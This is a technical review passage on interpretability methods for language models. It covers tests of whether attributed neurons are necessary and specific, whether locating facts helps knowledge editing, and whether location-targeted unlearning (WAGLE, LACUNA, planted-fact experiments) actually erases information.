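Neurons can be necessary for a task because they are necessary for everything. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) silenced just three neurons in Gemma-7B, which raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 9.98 to about 6 × 10²¹. Those three neurons would pass any test of necessity for paraphrases, arithmetic or French, and would beat nearly every random group. The check that exposes them is

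specificity = fall on the target task − average fall on other tasks

where each fall is a share of the accuracy above guessing. Without that adjustment, a task on which the model barely beats guessing has little accuracy to lose and will always look unharmed. A specificity near zero means that the neurons support something more general than the skill. The other tasks should include some with the same answer format, because neurons for choosing an option letter will look specific to paraphrases if all the other tasks involve free text.

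Small groups of components can pass an ablation test. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B reduced performance on mathematical word problems by about 41 per cent and general performance by 1 per cent. Replacing the heads' outputs with their mean values gave similar figures, and removing five random heads lowered the mathematics result by only 6 per cent. But removing the selected heads also lowered performance on plain arithmetic by 60 per cent, so they probably support calculation in general more than word problems.

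*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* ran this check on a larger scale. For each of 46 tasks in six models, it replaced the activations of the top 0.1 per cent of neurons with their values on the alternative input, then measured accuracy on the other tasks. Accuracy fell much more on tasks in the same domain, such as language, than on tasks in different domains. This is good evidence that the neurons are specific to a domain, which is a weaker claim than saying they are specific to a task.

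### A model with random weights

The last check is whether the score depends on what the model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues introduced it in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), a study of methods that highlight the parts of an image behind a network's decision. They replaced the network's weights with random values, either throughout the network (at once or progressively) or in only one layer at a time, and computed the highlights again. The usual measure is the Spearman correlation between the old scores and the new ones, which should be close to zero. If it stays high, the score reflects the input or the network's architecture rather than what the model has learned. Guided backpropagation, a popular method, failed this check. Integrated gradients did well in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), where the correlation fell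 to nearly zero as soon as the last layer was randomised.

When the scores are for neurons, the test is more informative if it randomises only the later layers. Randomising a neuron's own weights turns it into a different neuron, so almost any score will change and almost any method will pass. If only the later layers are randomised, the neuron's activation stays the same and only its effect on the output changes. Activation size fails this version, with a correlation of exactly 1 between old and new scores, because it doesn't depend on the later layers. The absolute value of activation times gradient may also stay correlated with its old value, since the old and new scores include the same activation. The signed score is less prone to this correlation because random later layers give the gradient a random sign.

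One check for skill neurons is to repeat the whole search on the random model. Wang and colleagues did this for their activation-based neurons, and the best one did barely better than guessing. A related test is to shuffle the labels, as in control tasks for probes, to see whether the result depends on the data.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that these tests are necessary but not sufficient, and that a score made of freshly drawn random numbers would pass them all. Failing may not be decisive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed, as did the ordinary gradient, so the outcome depends partly on the data. This check is best used to catch mistakes and can't replace the removal tests, because it shows little about whether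 the scores are right.

### The checks applied to the neuron empirical gradient

Zhao and colleagues ran some of these checks thoroughly and left out others:

| Check | Run? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with measured effects | Yes, for factual prompts | Correlations of 0.59 to 1.00 between NeurGrad and the measured slopes |
| Necessity | No | They shifted the top neurons to raise the right answer's probability, but did not remove them |
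| Sufficiency | No | |
| Matched random groups | No | They compared top neurons with those chosen by other methods, and skill neurons with lower-ranked groups |
| New prompts | Yes | The probes beat the model's own answers on most tasks |
| Reworded instructions and answers | Yes, for paraphrases | Stable under new instructions, but not under new answer tokens |
| Harm to other tasks | No | |
| Random weights | No | |

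The evidence is strongest for the claim that NeurGrad estimates a neuron's effect on a single token. But the test compared its estimates only with the slope for small shifts in activation, which gives little evidence about the effect of removing the neuron. The test also covered only factual questions that the models answered correctly, whereas the skill experiments used multiple-choice questions from 22 tasks, and Llama2-7B did badly on many of these tasks. Nobody has shown that the estimates are equally accurate for the multiple-choice questions.

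The claims about skill neurons rest entirely on prediction, since none of the experiments on the 22 tasks changed an activation to see whether performance fell. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap by listing adjusting neurons to change a skill as unexplored.

The skill neurons found with the neuron empirical gradient might not pass a necessity test. The magnitude vote ignores how large a gradient is, so a neuron with a tiny but very consistent gradient can rank first even though removing it would change almost nothing.

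The missing tests would have needed little compute by the study's standards. Removing the 32 neurons selected for paraphrases, and then each of 1,000 matched random groups, takes about a million forward passes on the 1,000 test questions. Measuring the slopes for one model took about two million, because it covered 100 neurons on each of 1,000 prompts, with 20 shifts per neuron.

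## Does knowing the location tell you what to edit or erase?

If a few neurons store a fact, changing them should change the model's output for that fact, so researchers often treat a successful edit as proof that they found where the fact is stored. Dai and colleagues supported their claim about knowledge neurons this way, by zeroing and doubling them. This inference can fail, as the toy network shows. Setting neuron A's output weights to zero lowers *F* from 2 to 0. Changing B's first output weight from 1 to 0.5 also lowers *F* to 0, even though B contributed nothing to *F* before the edit. The change makes B write (2, 4), so the layer's output becomes (4, 4).

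B's input weights are exactly twice A's, so the two edited networks give the same output for every input. Behavioural tests therefore can't distinguish the edits, although one deletes A's weights and the other leaves them in place and cancels their effect. In a large model, thousands of neurons respond to the same prompt, so there are many ways to cancel a fact's effect on the output without changing the neurons that hold it.

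### Causal tracing and the choice of layer

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work best where a fact seems to be stored. They located facts with causal tracing, which uses interventions instead of gradients. In one example, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the subject's tokens lowers this to 0.001. Causal tracing then restores the normal feed-forward outputs at one token, in a few neighbouring layers, and measures how much of the probability returns:

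tracing effect = (*P* restored − *P* noised) ÷ (*P* normal − *P* noised)

They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completed correctly, and used an editing method called ROME to make the model give a false answer for each one. ROME changes the output matrix of one feed-forward layer, by default layer 6. They repeated the edit at eight other layers and scored each attempt by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

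The locations found by tracing were a poor guide to where edits would succeed. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

These percentages are less decisive than they look. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from failures at the last layer, leaving little else for the tracing effect to explain. Hase and colleagues' other experiments are more convincing. They tried three more editing methods and four other goals, including erasing the fact. The layer then explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped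 most in an artificial task that copied causal tracing by adding noise to the subject.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, though only some happen to do so. An edit at one layer could then override what other layers have written to the residual stream. They conclude that causal tracing shows which activations carry a fact but doesn't show where to intervene. This is only indirect evidence about gradient-based scores, because the study located facts by layer and without gradients.

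### What knowledge neurons change

Dai and colleagues' method, which scores neurons with integrated gradients, finds neurons for grammar as readily as for facts. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied it to BERT's choice between singular ("this", "that") and plural ("these", "those") determiners. The method identified the same layer 9 neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and a single layer 10 neuron for 93 per cent of pairs with "this" and 75 per cent of pairs with "that".

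Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely, even though the search for the neuron had not used them. It also made "scattered" less likely, which is grammatical with a singular noun but more common with plural ones. Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, not a rule of grammar.

The edits rarely changed the model's choice. In the most affected test, the share of correct choices fell from 100 to 94.8 per cent. For facts, an earlier evaluation that Niu and colleagues cite found that editing knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer in 1.66 to 47.86 per cent of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

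This contradicts Dai and colleagues less than it seems to. They measured an average fall of 29 per cent after zeroing, which would take the right answer's probability from 0.60 to about 0.43, and that will often still be the highest. Both results are consistent with the selected neurons contributing to the answer along with many others, but not with the stronger claim that a handful of neurons stores the fact.

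ROME changed the target answer in at least 96 per cent of cases, but Niu and colleagues found that its edits didn't spread to closely related statements. After an edit made GPT-2 XL call Rome the capital of Canada, the model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit made it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues argue that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", which do not amount to knowledge.

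The failures show that ROME leaves much of a fact in place, but they are weaker evidence about where the fact is stored. A model could store "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" separately, so an edit could change the right location for one statement and miss the other. Whether a pattern that works in only one direction counts as knowledge depends partly on how knowledge is defined.

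### Erasing only the attributed parameters

Unlearning means making a trained model lose particular information without retraining it from scratch. Many methods first locate the parameters that matter for this information and then change only those, to try to preserve everything else. Li, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared ten kinds of method in *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* and rated only this kind "high" both for robust forgetting and for preserving the model's usefulness.

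*WAGLE* (2024) is a good example because its score uses gradients on both the data to forget and the data to keep. Let *L*f be the model's loss on the first, *L*r its loss on the second, and *w* a weight. The score is proportional to

*w* × ∂*L*f/∂*w* − (1/γ) × ∂*L*r/∂*w* × ∂*L*f/∂*w*

where γ estimates the average second derivative of *L*r. The first term is weight times gradient, the old pruning score. The second is positive when changing the weight moves both losses in the same direction, so subtracting it penalises weights whose adjustment would also damage what the model should keep. Suppose two weights are both 0.5 and have a forget gradient of 2, and γ is 1. If their gradients on the data to keep are 0.3 and −0.3, their scores are 0.4 and 1.6.

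Factoring the formula shows where the second term comes from:

∂*L*f/∂*w* × (*w* − (1/γ) × ∂*L*r/∂*w*)

The bracketed term is the value the weight would take after one step of Newton's method to minimise the loss on the data to keep. This matches the derivation, which assumes that the model keeps its performance on those data while the weight changes.

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) compared WAGLE and two other scores with random selection. They used 4,000 question-answer pairs about invented authors, aiming to make the model forget a tenth of them and retain the rest. For each method, they selected 10 per cent of the feed-forward neurons and applied the same unlearning procedure to only those neurons' output weights.

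A method can always forget more by damaging the model more, so the evaluation used two measures of the trade-off. The first is the area under a curve that plots how much the model forgot against how much it kept, across 21 mixtures of the original and unlearned weights. The second is the quality of forgetting at the point where general performance has fallen to 95 per cent of its original level. Higher is better on both.

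| How the neurons were chosen | Area, Llama-3.1-8B | Forgetting, Llama-3.1-8B | Area, OLMo2-7B | Forgetting, OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activation size × output norm | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

MemFlex picks neurons whose gradients are large on the data to forget and point in a sufficiently different direction from their gradients on the data to keep. Random selection did best in every column.

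The comparison is somewhat unfair to WAGLE, which scores individual weights. Lee and colleagues averaged its signed scores over each neuron's output weights, so opposite scores could cancel. They therefore also ran WAGLE on individual weights, updating the top 80 per cent as its inventors had done. WAGLE still did slightly worse than random selection, with an area of 0.532 against 0.536. However, a random 80 per cent of the weights will include about 80 per cent of those WAGLE chooses, so this test could hardly have shown a large advantage for WAGLE.

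### Facts planted in known neurons

Poor results for three scores could simply mean that the scores are bad. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues arranged to know the right location in advance:

1. Train a model on the data to keep, changing all its weights.
2. Choose a random 10 per cent of the feed-forward neurons, and train the model on the data to forget while changing only their output weights.
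3. Unlearn those data by changing either the same neurons or an equal number of random neurons from the other 90 per cent.

Knowing the location made almost no difference. Across four unlearning methods, two models and both measures of the trade-off, the p-values for the difference ranged from 0.31 to 0.72. With one method on Llama-3.1-8B, the area was 0.619 for the right neurons and 0.625 for the wrong ones. The experiment used no scores, so weak scores can't explain this result.

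Weak erasing methods might hide the benefit of knowing the location. Most unlearning methods change the model until its outputs look right, without specifying what should happen inside. Lee and colleagues therefore trained every feed-forward layer to reproduce its outputs from before the model learned the data. Training neurons in the wrong location achieved this about as well as training those in the right one.

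The result is easier to explain given that each random group in Llama-3.1-8B contained about 46,000 neurons scattered through the model. Many neurons in the wrong group would have been active on the same questions as those in the right group, and training could make them cancel the right group's output. Matching the old layer outputs doesn't rule this out, because different terms can add up to the same sum. The experiment is strong evidence that a model can stop expressing a fact without any change to the neurons that hold it, but it doesn't show whether the fact is gone.

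There is some evidence that unlearning methods often leave knowledge in a model's parameters. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) located parameter vectors that encode hundreds of concepts in two models. Existing unlearning methods barely altered these vectors and mostly suppressed their use. Directly ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to attacks designed to recover it. This supports the view that the usual methods are at fault when erasure fails, at least for concepts that have such a vector.

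### LACUNA

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, built models that allow a direct check of whether unlearning changes the right weights. They planted personal details of invented people in models with 1 and 7 billion parameters:

1. Divide 1,200 people into six groups, and assign each group its own random 5 per cent of the weights. Leave out the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two blocks.
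2. Continue pretraining on ordinary text mixed with documents and questions about these people. Text about a person changes only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text changes all of them.
3. Train the last two blocks to answer questions in a fixed format, using 150 of the people.
4. Designate three groups to forget and three to keep, and test only details that the model has memorised.

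The details include email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driving licence numbers. The models didn't memorise enough of these details when each group had only 1 or 2 per cent of the weights.

Boglioni and colleagues measured precision as the chance that a random weight from the forget groups' share has a higher "change score" than a random weight from elsewhere. A value of 0.5 means that the changes were unrelated to location, and 1 means perfect precision. They scored change in several ways, including its size and whether it reversed the change made during planting, and reported the highest result.

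They tested three existing methods. AlphaEdit edits the output matrices of a few early and middle feed-forward layers, MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to update, and SimNPO can change any weight. For comparison, they used the true location in a simple method called OracleGrad, which changes only the weights there to raise the loss on the data to forget and lower it on the data to keep. The table shows the results for email addresses in the smaller model.

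| Method | Precision | Tokens still correct, details to forget | Tokens correct, details to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100.0% |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100.0% |

Precision was similar for the other details and for the larger model, and no existing method exceeded 0.516. SimNPO usually erased the details well but did a lot of damage to the model's other knowledge. When it was used to unlearn email addresses in the larger model, the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 28.8 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for OracleGrad.

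Boglioni and colleagues then tried to recover the forgotten details by fine-tuning each unlearned model on other people's details and questioning it 200 times. Unlearning with OracleGrad led to the fewest leaked email addresses, which they take as a sign that precise unlearning deletes information instead of hiding it. For phone and licence numbers, SimNPO, despite its low precision, was as resistant to recovery as OracleGrad, so the link between precision and real deletion isn't consistent.

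OracleGrad has high precision by construction, but its other advantages may not come from knowing the location. It also differs from existing methods in its training objective and in how few weights it changes. The missing control would apply the same method to an equally large random set of weights outside the planted ones. Lee and colleagues ran this kind of control and found no benefit from using the right location, but they didn't test whether the data could resurface. Adding the control to LACUNA's resurfacing test would help settle whether location matters for permanent deletion.

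The low precision of existing methods is also weaker evidence about attribution than it might seem. The planted weights are scattered evenly through every matrix, so a method that selects whole matrices or modules must score close to 0.5 unless its changes inside them favour the right weights. Boglioni and colleagues checked inside the selected parts and found no improvement.

Gradients have a similar problem at the level of single weights. An output weight's gradient depends on the neuron's activation and the gradient at the layer's output, but not on whether training had been allowed to change that weight. The gradients of planted weights should therefore look much like those of other output weights in the same neuron. Planting details in whole neurons would be a fairer test of neuron scores. Boglioni and colleagues tried planting them in whole neurons and attention heads, and the models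 memorised about as much, but they ran the unlearning experiments only on scattered weights. They also didn't test WAGLE or any other score for individual weights.

Editing or erasing knowledge at the correct location may still harm other knowledge that relies on the same parts of the model. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six small models on Wikipedia. They varied the share of training steps in which biology articles could change only a small set of neurons and attention heads. The larger this share, the more the model's internal representations of biology differed from those of other subjects.

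They then made every model unlearn biology, using unlearning methods that were given no information about the special neurons. With two methods, the models with the most separate representations had about a quarter of the damage to other subjects for the same amount of forgetting. With a third method, the damage was only 1.3 times lower and the results overlapped. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the training may have changed more than the separation of subjects. Still, poor unlearning can evidently result from how a model organises its knowledge, as well as from a bad score or a weak erasing method.

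### Locations that move during training

Locating parameters before training assumes that the same ones will be important afterwards. *Navigating by Old Maps* tested this by fine-tuning Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on various tasks and repeatedly measuring the effect of each connection between weight matrices. The total change in these effects, called the "circuit distance", grew during training even when the model already answered every example correctly.

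The distance was larger for attention than for feed-forward layers. Part of this gap may arise because the distance is summed over connections and the models have far more attention components. Comparing tasks avoids this problem. In Mistral-7B, the feed-forward distance (in units of 0.00001) was 0.84 for continuing a repeated pattern and 0.74 for reversing a list, but 0.46 and 0.41 for two sets of factual questions. The feed-forward components that matter for facts therefore seem relatively stable.

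The paper then reports fine-tuning Mistral-7B on arithmetic while changing only 800 components. Choosing them by their importance before training gave better accuracy than changing the whole model, but no clear advantage over choosing 800 at random. Most of the benefit apparently came from changing fewer parameters.

Location mattered slightly more for unlearning facts. The table compares unlearning biological knowledge with unlearning the ability to continue a repeated pattern. Forgetting is one minus accuracy on the unlearned task, and retention is accuracy on a separate set of science questions.

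| Components changed | Biology: forgetting | Biology: retention | Pattern: forgetting | Pattern: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.685 | 0.467 | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Random | 0.716 | 0.441 | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Located | 0.736 | 0.457 | 0.955 | 0.367 |

Editing the located components beat editing random ones by 2.0 points on forgetting and 1.6 on retention for biology, and by 0.3 and 0.8 for the pattern. *Navigating by Old Maps* attributes the difference to the stability of feed-forward layers, and argues that earlier locate-then-update methods succeeded because they were tested mostly on facts. The differences are in the expected direction, but they are small for a comparison of two tasks.

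In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the whole model on arithmetic, located the important components in the fine-tuned model, and then retrained the original model with only those components free to change. This worked better than locating the components before any training, which suggests that part of the problem is when they are located. But the method defeats its purpose in practice, because it requires fine-tuning the whole model first.

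The paper suggests that gradients might predict the later locations. On arithmetic, components chosen by WAGLE and the privacy score DEPN had circuit distances of 1.31 and 1.29, compared with 1.55 for a method that learns which connections to keep. But a smaller distance didn't mean better performance. A third gradient-based method had the smallest distance, 1.27, but its arithmetic accuracy was 0.73, compared with 0.74 for the method with the largest distance.
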